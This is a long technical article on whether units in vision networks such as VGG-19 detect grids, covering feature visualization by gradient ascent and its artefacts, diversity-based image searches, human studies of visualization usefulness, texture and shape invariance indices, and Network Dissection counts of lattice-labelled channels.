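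These numbers measure entire networks that learned one detection task, so they aren't direct evidence about individual units in an image classifier. Reith and Wandell didn't examine individual units, and ResNet-18 could have reached its score without any grid units. The task also required few of the properties that define grid units. Each texture always appeared in the same position, so the network didn't need phase invariance, and it only had to tell the texture from a uniform background, not from the stripes or single crossings that a grid contains.

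## What do optimised images reveal, and when do they mislead?

Drawn patterns can only test a hypothesis about a unit, and for the dark-grid unit the hypothesis came from optimised images. A program makes these by adjusting an image's pixels until a chosen unit or channel responds strongly. The result shows one combination of features that produces a strong response, but not how the unit responds to weaker versions of the pattern. Some of the repetition in the image may also come from the method rather than the unit.

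### Gradient ascent on an image

Training changes a network's weights to suit a set of images. Gradient ascent on an image keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. Starting from random noise, the program calculates how much a small increase in each pixel would raise the unit's output, then changes all the pixels in proportion. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

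x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

where x is the image, f is the unit's output and η sets the size of the step. For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the program took 2560 steps.

For a single 3×3 filter with −1 in its left column and +1 in its right, the gradient at each pixel is the weight that covers it. Every step darkens the left column and lightens the right, and this would go on forever if the program didn't limit the image's norm. With the norm fixed, the final image is a picture of the filter. In a deeper layer, the gradient also depends on which ReLUs are active and which positions hold the maximum at each pooling step, and these change during the search. The search then reaches a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, even if a very different image would produce a higher activation.

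When an image is optimised at a fixed norm, the strength of each feature in it reflects how much that feature contributes to the response. For the earlier filter, which gives 1.0 to a vertical grating and 0.2 to a horizontal one, the best image has vertical stripes five times as strong as the horizontal ones. It would look like vertical stripes with faint lines across them. Adding the faint lines raises the response by only 2 per cent, from 1.0 for vertical stripes alone to 1.02.

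An optimised image of a grid can't show how strictly a unit requires both directions, because the image doesn't depend on the unit's threshold. The model grid unit described earlier computes ReLU(H + V − b), and subtracting the constant b doesn't change which image excites the unit most. That image is an even grid whether b is 0 or 1, but plain stripes excite the unit strongly when b is 0 and not at all when b is 1.

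### One unit or a whole channel

Optimisation can maximise a unit's output at one position or a channel's total output over all positions. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximise a whole channel. In VGG-19's conv3_1, each channel has 56×56 = 3136 positions for a 224×224 image, and one copy of the pattern the unit detects excites only the few positions near it. Adding copies raises the total until they start to interfere, so channel images repeat even when the unit detects a single cross. The spacing depends on how tightly the copies can pack, not on any spacing the unit is tuned to.

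The channel objective can also remove the pattern that a unit detects from the optimised image. When Cadena and colleagues optimised images for a single conv3_1 unit, they found that it responded most strongly to a circular pattern in the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing towards the bottom left. They then optimised an image twice as large as the receptive field to maximise the unit's average response over all crops of it, which is close to maximising the whole channel. The resulting image looked like a field of oriented edges and did not contain the circular pattern.

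The circle can't be in the top right of every crop at once, so the search produces features that overlapping crops can share. Someone who saw only this larger image might mistake the unit for a texture detector. An easy check is to compare the image for a single unit with the image for its channel. If both show the same grid, tiling across positions can't be the cause.

Repetition can still arise inside one receptive field, because a unit may add up detections from several places. If the image's norm is fixed, nine separate crosses can each have a third of the contrast of a single cross. A unit that sums nine cross detectors then responds 9 × 1/3 = 3 times as strongly as it would to one bold cross. Its optimised image will be full of crosses, even though the unit requires neither even spacing nor a particular number of crosses. If a unit takes the maximum instead of the sum, its optimised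 image has one bold cross. The repeated lines in the dark-grid unit's images are therefore some evidence that repetition raises its response, but a sum over positions would explain them as well as a detector of regular spacing would.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends looking at optimised images for single units in later layers, where receptive fields cover much of the input, because the patterns there become complex enough for their arrangement to matter.

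### Searching for a varied set of images

A single optimised image can't distinguish a phase-invariant unit from a phase-sensitive one, since both produce stripes at one phase. Repeating the search from different noise may not reveal the difference either. When Cadena and colleagues ran it six times on their simulated complex cell, four runs ended at the same image. The cell responds well at every phase but slightly better at one, and gradient ascent moves towards that phase.

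Their alternative optimises a batch of n images together, and maximises

L = Σ yᵢ + α · Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum is the unit's total activation over the batch. Each image is exactly the size of the receptive field, so the unit has only one position per image.

The second sum favours images that look natural. P(xᵢ) is the probability of an image under PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Cadena and colleagues used a version trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They set α to 0.0005 after seeing the results of an exploratory experiment.

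The last term is λ times the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. It is the Euclidean distance between their activations in the preceding convolutional layer (conv2_2 for conv3_1). The activations are compared position by position, so shifting a grid sideways counts as a difference.

Cadena and colleagues use the minimum distance between images because the mean can be high even when some images are duplicates. For example, if six gratings differ only in phase, and three have one phase and three the opposite phase, the 15 pairs differ by 108 degrees on average. Six evenly spaced phases have the same average, so the mean phase difference can't distinguish full coverage from two clusters of copies. The minimum can, because it is 0 for the clusters and 60 degrees for the even spacing. Cadena and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two clusters maximise the mean Euclidean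 distance. This is wrong for pure sine gratings, where even spacing gives a mean about 24 per cent higher, though a high mean still doesn't rule out duplicates.

Increasing the weight λ makes the optimised images more varied but lowers their average activation. Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48, and kept the largest for which the average activation stayed above a threshold. For the simulated complex cell, the threshold was 80 per cent of the maximum, and the chosen λ of 2 produced six gratings with evenly spaced phases. Larger values added images that were poor stimuli. For VGG-19 and ResNet-50, they set the threshold at 90 per cent after inspecting the images.

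How much a set of grids can reveal depends on the minimum response each grid must produce, here 90 per cent of the peak. In the H + V model, the lines in one direction must be at least 35 per cent as strong as the lines in the other to meet this limit when b = 0, and at least 60 per cent as strong when b = 1. A varied set can therefore reveal something about the unit's own threshold, which a single optimised image can't. Lowering the 90 per cent limit in steps and recording when the second set of lines fades would reveal more.

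*Feature Visualization* also optimises several images at once, but it measures similarity differently. For every pair of channels, it multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products over the whole image. These sums discard position, so two copies of a grid with different phases count as nearly identical. Optimising with this measure can reveal different textures or colours that drive a unit, but it does almost nothing to make the search vary the phase.

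Either method can introduce irrelevant differences. *Feature Visualization* reports that the pressure for variety sometimes adds unrelated features, such as eyes. Variety can also correct a wrong impression. The single optimised image for unit 143 in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, looked like the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur, and photographs broadly confirmed this.

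### Baseballs, stripes and stray lines

One advantage of optimisation over searching a dataset is that it can separate features that occur together in photographs. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 6 in mixed4a. The photographs that activate this unit suggest that it detects baseballs, while its optimised image suggests stripes. The stitching on a baseball could explain both. A grid unit could cause the same confusion if the photographs that activated it most all showed fences, or all showed tiled bathrooms.

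The optimised image doesn't show whether the baseball unit responds to stripes, the ball or the stitches. If the image was optimised for the whole channel, as most in the article were, one short row of stitches could have been repeated across it to form a field of stripes. Testing the unit on plain stripes, a ball without stitches and a single row of stitches would help distinguish these possibilities.

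An optimised image can also contain features that contribute to the response without being what the unit mainly detects. The images for InceptionV1's curve detectors show small lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect called combing. It also appears in line detectors and in networks trained on other photographs, so it isn't specific to one optimisation run. The lines could come from real objects, such as the spokes of wheels and the marks around the rims of clock faces. They could also be a side effect of how the network builds the detector. Edge units in conv2d1 receive negative input from perpendicular lines, and a later unit might use this to limit how strongly other edges suppress it. None of these explanations is clearly better supported than the others.

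Combing, in which many short lines cross a longer one, can make a line detector look like a grid detector because the pattern resembles part of a mesh. To check, an experimenter could erase the short lines from the optimised image, rescale the image to its original norm and measure the unit's response again. If the response barely changes, the unit is a line detector with a weak secondary preference for perpendicular lines. If it falls sharply, the perpendicular lines are part of what the unit detects.

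### Checkerboards in the gradient

Without constraints, gradient ascent usually produces fine, meaningless noise that still excites the unit. Some of this noise is periodic. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces the periodic part to how the gradient passes backwards through a layer.

Each output's gradient flows back to every pixel its filter covers. A filter 3 pixels wide with stride 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 receive gradient from two outputs, but pixel 4 receives it from one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions while others receive two or one. This unevenness repeats every 2 pixels, whatever the image contains.

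Pixels receive unequal numbers of gradient contributions whenever the filter's width isn't a multiple of its stride. InceptionV1's 7×7 first-layer filters have stride 2, so each pixel receives between 9 and 16 contributions. AlexNet's 11×11 filters have stride 4, which gives between 4 and 9 contributions in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels. Odena and colleagues found that image-generating networks often learn weights that cause similar patterns even when every pixel receives the same number of contributions.

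VGG-19 should be less prone to regular checkerboards because its convolutions have stride 1 and its 2×2 pooling blocks don't overlap. But max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each block, which Odena and colleagues believe causes a less organised fine noise. *Feature Visualization* shows checkerboards in InceptionV1's gradients after each strided or pooling layer, but says the causes of the noise are only partly understood.

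Consecutive strided layers can produce patterns at several scales, with periods equal to the running products of the strides. An experimenter should therefore compare the period of any grid in an optimised image with these products.

| Layer | Strides up to this layer | Suspicious periods (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, conv3_1 | 2, 2 | 2, 4 |
| InceptionV1, conv2d2 | 2, 2 | 2, 4 |
| InceptionV1, mixed3a | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 8 |
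| InceptionV1, mixed4a | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| AlexNet, third layer | 4, 2, 2 | 4, 8, 16 |

A grid whose spacing matches the network's stride isn't necessarily an artefact, because a unit can prefer lines 4 pixels apart. One check is to shift the optimised image by one or two pixels. A pattern that depends on its alignment with the strides should lose much of its effect, while a phase-tolerant grid unit should keep responding. Another check is to run the same optimisation on an untrained copy of the network. Odena and colleagues saw checkerboards from image generators before any training, so a lattice that also appears in the untrained classifier probably comes from the architecture. The best check is to draw a clean grid with the same spacing and measure the unit's response to it.

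The usual remedy for this noise is to transform the image at random before each optimisation step. Odena and colleagues show that shifting the image between steps cancels some of the checkerboard. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also uses this method because plain optimisation still produces high-frequency artefacts.

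For grid units, large image shifts between optimisation steps favour repeating textures, a bias that optimising a single unit was meant to avoid. A conv3_1 unit's receptive field is only 24 pixels wide, so if the image moves by up to 24 pixels between steps, the pattern has to excite the unit wherever it lands. Shifts of 1 to 4 pixels should disrupt artefacts with periods of 2 and 4 while leaving most of the receptive field's layout intact.

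Other remedies have their own biases. *Feature Visualization* reports that penalising fine detail also suppresses real edges. The penalty could therefore make a unit appear to prefer a coarser grid than it does. Cadena and colleagues instead reduced the high frequencies in the gradient by dividing each component by the square root of its frequency. This doesn't change which images score best, but it can affect which local maximum the search reaches. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns more generally that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network.

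### How well do optimised images predict a unit's behaviour?

If an optimised image explains a unit, people who see it should be able to predict the unit's response to other images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants chose which of two photographs excited a channel more strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing optimised images and 92 per cent after seeing photographs that excite the channel, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

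That task could favour photographs because the test images were photographs too. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that depends more on knowing what causes a response. They took a photograph that strongly excites an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a 90×90 patch covered. They placed the patch to reduce the channel's average activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

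The experiment involved 323 online participants and two of the researchers. Each online participant saw one of five kinds of reference: nine optimised images, nine photographs, a mixture, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or nothing. Those who saw optimised images were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who saw nothing and 66 to 67 per cent for those who saw the other references. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, a strategy that needs no information about the channel, gave 63 per cent, about 4 points less than participants achieved with optimised images.

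This task would be a poor test of a grid unit. A 90×90 patch covers about 16 per cent of a 224×224 image and can hide a dog's whole head. But if a mesh fills the photograph, most of it stays visible wherever the patch goes. The two copies would then produce similar activations, and participants tended to perform worse when the difference in activation was small.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task of choosing between two photographs to nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from over 1,900 participants. Each participant saw references for both strong and weak activation. For every network, participants were about 80 per cent accurate when the references were photographs and less accurate when they were optimised images. Optimised images worked significantly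 better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the idea that fine noise is part of the problem. Photographs were still far more helpful for the robust network.

These numbers are averages over many kinds of units. A repeating grid may be easier to recognise in an optimised image than a distorted animal, but none of the three experiments measured this. The experiments do show that an optimised image can look clear to a researcher and still be a weak basis for predicting a unit's responses.

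In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that optimised images can be completely wrong. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished, with 99.49 per cent accuracy, photographs from the synthetic images produced during optimisation. The circuit left the output of each unit in the last layer unchanged for photographs but replaced it with a different unit's output for synthetic images, so gradient ascent produced an image for the wrong unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 channels of one layer produce nearly identical optimised images without changing the network's accuracy.

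Nobody has tampered with the networks that contain the known candidates for grid units, so the more relevant result concerns an ordinary InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues optimised images for the units that represent object classes, then compared how these images and photographs activated each layer. In the first two thirds of the layers, an optimised image of a class was about as dissimilar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

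A grid unit in conv3_1 has only four convolutional layers below it, so a synthetic image can excite it by fewer unusual routes. An experimenter could still make the same comparison by checking whether the optimised grids and the photographs that most excite the dark-grid unit activate similar channels in conv2_2. If they don't, the grids may drive the unit in a way that photographs never do.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's best and worst images doesn't guarantee correct predictions about other images, even if the function is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. The H + V unit is an example, because its best image is the same at either threshold. Optimised images may still often be informative. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using them to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

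*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from optimising images for a network that predicts human brain activity. For a brain area known to respond to faces, the images were consistently face-like. However, the run with the highest activation didn't always produce the clearest face, so the paper recommends inspecting several runs rather than only the strongest. Similarly, if only one of several runs for a possible grid unit produces a tidy lattice, it is weak evidence that the unit detects grids.

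*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to make optimised images resemble real ones more closely. It identifies repetitive patterns as a common flaw of existing methods, especially on newer networks. Its method takes real image patches that excite a unit and synthesises an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution, rather than maximising the unit's activation. An image with far more repetition than the real patches would score badly. In a test with human participants, the resulting images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods.

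This should suppress false grids caused by tiling, but it makes the result depend on the photographs. The method sorts each channel's activations by size before comparing them, so the comparison within a channel ignores position, and evenly spaced lines could score much the same as uneven ones. If a unit's strongest photographs all show fences, the synthesised image may also include posts and grass. Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response, but the posts would remain if the unit responds to them at all. Only testing the unit on a drawn grid without posts would show whether it needs them.

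## Do grid units detect texture or shape?

Cadena and colleagues classify the dark-grid unit as a texture detector because its pattern can appear anywhere in the receptive field. By contrast, they call the unit in channel 22 of the same layer a shape detector, meaning that the parts of its pattern have to be in particular places but can be slightly deformed. This unit responds to a circle in the lower half of its receptive field and is sensitive to the circle's location, but tolerates changes in its size and colour. Both labels describe individual units, not whether a whole network relies on texture to classify images.

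A grid seems to count as both texture and shape. Its crossings have a shape, since two lines have to meet at about a right angle, but their positions don't matter. Position separates the two categories, so a unit that needs a crossing at the centre of its receptive field is a shape detector, and one that accepts crossings anywhere is a texture detector.

Cadena and colleagues measured each kind of tolerance with its own index. Both indices start from the unit's templates, the six images found by the search for varied images. Each index is a ratio whose denominator is the unit's average response to the templates.

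### Shifting the pattern

The shift-invariance index measures how well a unit keeps responding when its pattern moves. It uses the double-size image described earlier, which Cadena and colleagues optimised for the unit's average response to all crops. The index is that average divided by the average response to the templates. It is close to 1 if the unit responds to its pattern at any phase, and much lower if the unit responds only when the pattern is in one place.

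For a conv3_1 unit, an image 48 pixels wide contains 625 crops of 24×24 pixels. Each crop fades towards its edges, with contrast falling to 37 per cent about 10 pixels from the centre. If a grid's lines are 8 pixels apart, the clearly visible part of a crop spans a little over two periods.

The cross-shaped filter described earlier shows how the index separates the categories. On a grid of lines 4 pixels apart, the filter's response is 5 when centred on a crossing. After a ReLU, its average response over all 16 positions is 0.94, or 19 per cent of that peak. The filter therefore behaves like a shape detector on this grid, though another texture might give a higher average.

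Suppose a later unit takes the largest output of this filter in a 4×4 block of positions. Every block contains a crossing, so the unit outputs 5 however the grid is shifted, and the ratio rises to 1. The unit would now count as a texture detector, but it would also output 5 for a single plus sign anywhere in the block. A high shift-invariance index therefore doesn't show that a unit requires repetition.

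### Averaging pairs of templates

The linear-combination index measures whether a unit still responds when two of its templates are blended. Cadena and colleagues took the 15 possible pairs of six templates, averaged each pair pixel by pixel, rescaled the result to the norm of the templates and recorded the unit's response. The index is the average response to the 15 blends divided by the average response to the templates.

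For two gratings that differ only in phase, by an angle δ, the blend is

½ · [cos(x) + cos(x + δ)] = cos(δ/2) · cos(x + δ/2)

This is a grating with the same spacing and an intermediate phase. Rescaling restores its strength, so a complex cell responds to it about as well as to the originals. Gratings with opposite phases are an exception because they cancel to an even grey. Six evenly spaced phases form 15 pairs, three of which are opposite, so even a perfectly phase-invariant cell could score as low as 0.8. A complex cell also responds to every crop of a large grating, so it scores high on both indices.

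Shape detectors can pass this test for a similar reason. The contours in the circle unit's templates have a wavy cross-section whose phase varies from image to image. Blending two of these templates produces another circle, perhaps with a different size or colour.

Blending two grids with different rotations usually destroys the pattern. For example, suppose a grid is made of two perpendicular gratings, each with strength 0.71. Blending it with a copy rotated by 45 degrees produces four gratings, each with strength 0.5 after rescaling, and the result looks like neither grid.

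How far the response falls depends on how the network builds the unit. In the model described earlier, several copies of a grid unit at different rotations each apply a threshold b, and a later unit adds up their outputs. For this pair, the model gives:

| Threshold b | Response to either grid | Response to the blend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
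| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

The response falls only if the threshold is above about 0.59. The alternative design, which adds all directions before applying one threshold, responds more strongly to the blend than to the grids at any threshold. The index could therefore help distinguish the two designs.

Cadena and colleagues found that blending substantially lowered the responses of texture detectors, and place the dark-grid unit at the texture end of the spectrum. This favours a strict threshold before the sum over rotations, but not conclusively, because the templates also differ in position. Shifting a sine-wave grid sideways by half its spacing and blending it with the original cancels the vertical stripes and leaves only horizontal ones, which would lower the response in either design. A cleaner test would blend drawn grids that differ only in rotation.

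A unit that tolerates almost no variation scores close to 1 on the linear-combination index, just like one that tolerates large deformations. The low-tolerance unit scores high because its templates are nearly identical, and so are their blends. A high score is therefore evidence of tolerance only if the templates are clearly different.

### VGG-19 and ResNet-50

In many of the VGG-19 layers that Cadena and colleagues examined, the two indices are anticorrelated, most clearly in the four layers of conv3. Units that tolerate shifts tend to fail the blending test. The indices' shared denominator can't explain this, because it would tend to push both up or down together.

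Complex cells score high on both indices, so the anticorrelation isn't inevitable. It suggests that many phase-invariant units in conv3 detect something more complicated than a single grating, such as a grid or another pattern that blending disrupts. But some units with a low shift-invariance index and a high linear-combination index may have little tolerance of any kind.

Higher layers also tend to be less shift-invariant than lower ones. The receptive field grows from 24 pixels in conv3_1 to 48 in conv3_4, so to keep a high index, a unit in conv3_4 has to respond to its pattern at every position across a patch four times the area. Pooling makes units more tolerant of shifts as depth increases, but conv3 has no pooling between its layers.

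The results for ResNet-50 were very different. Cadena and colleagues tested its early layers, up to its fourth block, whose receptive fields are similar in size to those they studied in VGG-19. They found almost no units for which crops of the optimised texture looked like the templates, and the shift-invariance indices were closer to zero than in VGG-19. But blends of the templates resembled the templates and still produced strong responses, which the researchers interpret as widespread tolerance to small deformations.

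The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the lack of phase invariance. The ResNet-50 templates were on average less varied than those from VGG-19, and blending similar images changes them less. The linear-combination index could therefore be high partly because some units have little tolerance.

The comparison with ResNet-50 shows that a phase-invariant grid unit in VGG-19 need not have a counterpart at a similar depth in another network trained on the same photographs. It doesn't show that ResNet-50 lacks grid units. A unit can be a grid unit even if it responds to the grid at only one phase, and phase-invariant grid units could also appear in ResNet-50's later layers.

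### Does this explain why VGG is good at textures?

VGG networks have a reputation for producing better synthetic textures than newer networks, and Cadena and colleagues suggest that VGG's phase-invariant units could be the reason. The method in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) passes a photograph of a texture through VGG-19 and sums the products of each pair of channels' activations. It then adjusts a new image until its sums match the photograph's. *Feature Visualization* uses the same kind of sums to compare images, and style transfer uses them to redraw one image in the style of another.

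These sums discard position, so the method provides most of the phase invariance even if every unit is sensitive to phase. Phase-invariant units might still help, but the method may not need them.

*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports that a single convolutional layer with random filters can often match, and sometimes exceed, the quality of VGG-19's textures. Since a single filter's response depends on phase, this suggests that good textures don't require phase-invariant units. The result also conflicts with the earlier VGG-19 paper, which reported that networks with random weights failed.

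Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, attribute ResNet's poor style transfer to its shortcut connections. Removing these connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights drastically improved its style transfer. Adding them to a similar network that resembled VGG made the results much worse.

They attribute this to shortcuts, which let large activations build up from layer to layer. A block adds its output to an input that is never negative, so a large activation grows unless the block produces a large negative value to cancel it. A few channels then dominate the sums in the deeper layers, and the program reproduces a few patterns and neglects the rest.

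Wang and colleagues tested this by smoothing the activations before computing the sums. They replaced each activation F in a layer by

exp(F) / Σ exp(F)

where the sum runs over all the layer's activations. This left the network unchanged, including any lack of phase invariance in its units. In an online comparison, people preferred the images from a trained ResNet-50 with smoothing to those without it 83 per cent of the time. They also preferred them to images from an ordinary VGG-19 67 per cent of the time. Most of these experiments concerned style transfer, but smoothing also gave more varied patterns in texture synthesis.

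This is strong evidence that ResNet-50 doesn't need more phase-invariant units to do well. It doesn't rule out that the shortcuts also reduce phase invariance. An experimenter could test this by training a ResNet-50 without shortcuts and measuring the shift-invariance index in its early layers.

Robustness to small deliberate changes in the input is another possible explanation for VGG's advantage in style transfer. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist such changes. The robust network produced far better images than the ordinary one, and they seemed roughly as good as VGG-19's, though slightly noisier. Nakano chose the best result for each network by eye, so the comparison is informal. In a published reply, the researchers whose work prompted the experiment reported that the first few layers of VGG-16 and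 AlexNet are almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues object that VGG also works with random weights, so its advantage can't depend on what it learned.

VGG's advantage may also be smaller than commonly thought. *Is Bigger Always Better* (2023) compared 28 networks and found that GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2 can produce style transfer of similar quality to VGG-19's. MobileNetV2 has shortcuts too, but it doesn't apply a ReLU after adding them, so it should have less build-up if Wang and colleagues' explanation is right. Together, these results make phase invariance an unlikely explanation for VGG's success with textures, though none of the experiments measured phase invariance directly.

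### Neurons that are part texture and part shape

Cadena and colleagues applied their search for varied images to a network trained to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1. They found the familiar simple and complex cells, but no other major kind of invariance. Neuroscientists have since extended the crop test to living neurons.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found a more complicated result in mice. They recorded neurons' responses to 5100 photographs and trained networks to predict them. For each neuron, they synthesised 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while each kept the predicted response to at least 85 per cent of its maximum. The next day, they showed the mice images and checked the predictions against the same neurons' responses.

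A few neurons behaved like texture detectors, and the varied images that activated each one looked like crops of one larger texture. Many others responded to different crops of a texture in one part of the receptive field, but only when the rest contained a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

To test this, they optimised a texture for the whole receptive field, as Cadena and colleagues had done, and showed crops of it to neurons chosen mainly for their high invariance. The crops produced on average 31 per cent of the response to the original varied images. When the crops filled only the variable part and the fixed part stayed as it was in the neuron's best image, the response was 86 per cent. Erasing either part of the best image reduced the response, to 33 per cent for the variable part and 74 per cent for the fixed part.

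This shows a limitation of the shift-invariance index, which averages over the whole receptive field. A unit with an index of 0.5 could be moderately tolerant of shifts everywhere, or it could respond to a mesh at any phase on one side, but only if the other side contains a smooth surface, as at the edge of a fence. Ding and colleagues note that their neurons resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which also combine a fine pattern with a coarse one. An experimenter could look for such units in VGG-19 by keeping one part of a template fixed and filling the rest with different crops of a grid.

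Other researchers have applied newer searches for varied images to networks, but these don't test the contrast between VGG-19 and ResNet-50. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searches for images that preserve a unit's response while differing as much as possible from a reference image at an earlier stage of the network. The search is evolutionary and doesn't need gradients, so it could also work directly on neurons. In ResNet-50, maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer mostly changed texture, and maximising it in a late layer mostly changed pose. However, the main targets were the object-class units at the end of the network, so these results don't show how phase-invariant the early units are.

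### A different test for texture

Some studies use "texture-selective" for a different property. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, compared units' responses to 225 synthetic textures and 225 noise images. Each noise image had the same component gratings as a texture, at the same strengths but with random phases. Their index for a unit is

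(response to textures − response to noise) / (response to textures + response to noise)

In a variant of AlexNet, the average was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. A value of 0.18 means the response is about 44 per cent higher for textures than for noise.

These averages cover units in general, and Laskar and colleagues' index would be a poor way to find grid units because it measures sensitivity to how a pattern's gratings line up. Randomising the phases of the two gratings in a sine-wave grid only moves the grid. A phase-invariant grid unit would respond equally to both images and score 0, although Cadena and colleagues would call it a texture detector. In a grid of thin lines, randomising the phases of the weaker gratings would also blur the lines, so a unit that needs thin lines might score above 0. The shift-invariance index instead measures tolerance to changes in the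 whole pattern's position.

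## How many grid units are there, and does training create them?

Counting the grid units in a whole layer from optimised images is slow because a person has to interpret the images. Network Dissection automates the counting by comparing a network's activity with labelled images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and several other networks. The method scores whole channels, which the paper calls units.

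### From activations to a label

The labelled images come from Broden, a collection that merges several datasets and has 1197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Its 47 texture labels include grid, chequered, honeycombed and meshed. Most Broden labels apply to individual pixels, but texture labels apply to the whole image.

The program runs every image through the network and records the channel's output at every position. It finds the threshold that the output exceeds at 0.5 per cent of these positions. A layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels, so the program enlarges the channel's output to the size of the image by interpolation. Every pixel where the enlarged output exceeds the threshold counts as active.

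For each label, the program then computes the intersection over union:

IoU = (area that is active and has the label) / (area that is active, has the label, or both)

Both areas are totals over all images with at least one label of the same category, which for "grid" means the texture images. A channel counts as a detector if its IoU for some label exceeds 0.04. If several labels pass, the channel gets the one with the highest IoU.

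### Why texture scores stay low

Even a perfect texture detector usually has an IoU far below 1, so 0.04 is not as poor a match as it sounds. Suppose each of the 47 texture labels has 100 images, and a channel is active on 0.5 per cent of their total area, which equals 23.5 whole images. If all of that active area falls on grid images, the IoU is 23.5/100, or about 0.24. The label covers every pixel of a grid image, so the inactive areas lower the IoU, even where they are blurred corners or the blank insides of cells.

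The same assumptions show how much of a channel's active area has to lie on grid images for a given score:

| IoU for "grid" | Share of active area on grid images |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | 2% (chance) |
| 0.04 | 20% |
| 0.07 | 34% |
| 0.13 | 60% |
| 0.24 | 100% |

A channel at the cut-off is therefore about ten times as likely as chance to be active on a grid, but four fifths of its active area can be on other textures.

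The ceiling of 0.24 can change because the program sets the activation threshold on all of Broden, so a channel that prefers textures can be active on more than 0.5 per cent of the texture images' area. If it is active on 1 per cent, the ceiling rises to 0.47, and the channel needs only 12 per cent of its active area on grids to pass. Zhou and colleagues report that looser activation thresholds give more channels generic labels such as colours and textures, perhaps partly because the ceiling rises.

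A channel can be labeled "grid" without being a grid unit. The label means that the channel matches grid images better than striped, lined or banded ones, which resembles the comparison between a grid and its component gratings. But the photographs differ in contrast, and their stripes run in different directions. A channel that detects only vertical stripes could match "grid" better than "striped", because it would miss photographs of horizontal and diagonal stripes, while nearly every upright grid contains vertical lines.

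Real grid units can also fail the test. The dark-grid unit in VGG-19 prefers dark lines at a particular spacing, but photographs of grids also show light lines and other spacings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a channel gets a low IoU if it detects something much more specific than the label. Counting "grid" labels could therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of grid units.

People often disagreed with Network Dissection's texture labels. Zhou and colleagues showed online raters the image patches that most excited a channel and asked whether a label described most of them. For texture channels in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, conv3, 42 per cent of the votes supported Network Dissection's label, compared with 83 per cent for descriptions that people had written. These figures cover all kinds of texture but only channels for which raters had already accepted a human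 description. In one disagreement over a grid-like pattern, people described a channel in conv4 of an AlexNet trained on scenes as "windows", while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered".

### Lattice labels in AlexNet

The fullest count for a network trained partly on ImageNet comes from MIT CSAIL, which published the best label for every conv3 channel of an AlexNet. The network was trained on both ImageNet and Places, a large set of scene photographs. Of the 384 channels, 110 pass the cut-off. Eight of these match "grid" best, six match "chequered", and one each matches "honeycombed", "waffled", "meshed", "crosshatched" and "woven". In total, 19 channels, or 5 per cent of the layer, have a lattice label.

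This number depends heavily on the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other. In this layer, a cut-off of about 0.025 would give 28 lattice channels, and one of about 0.065 would give nine (four for "grid", four for "chequered" and one for "honeycombed").

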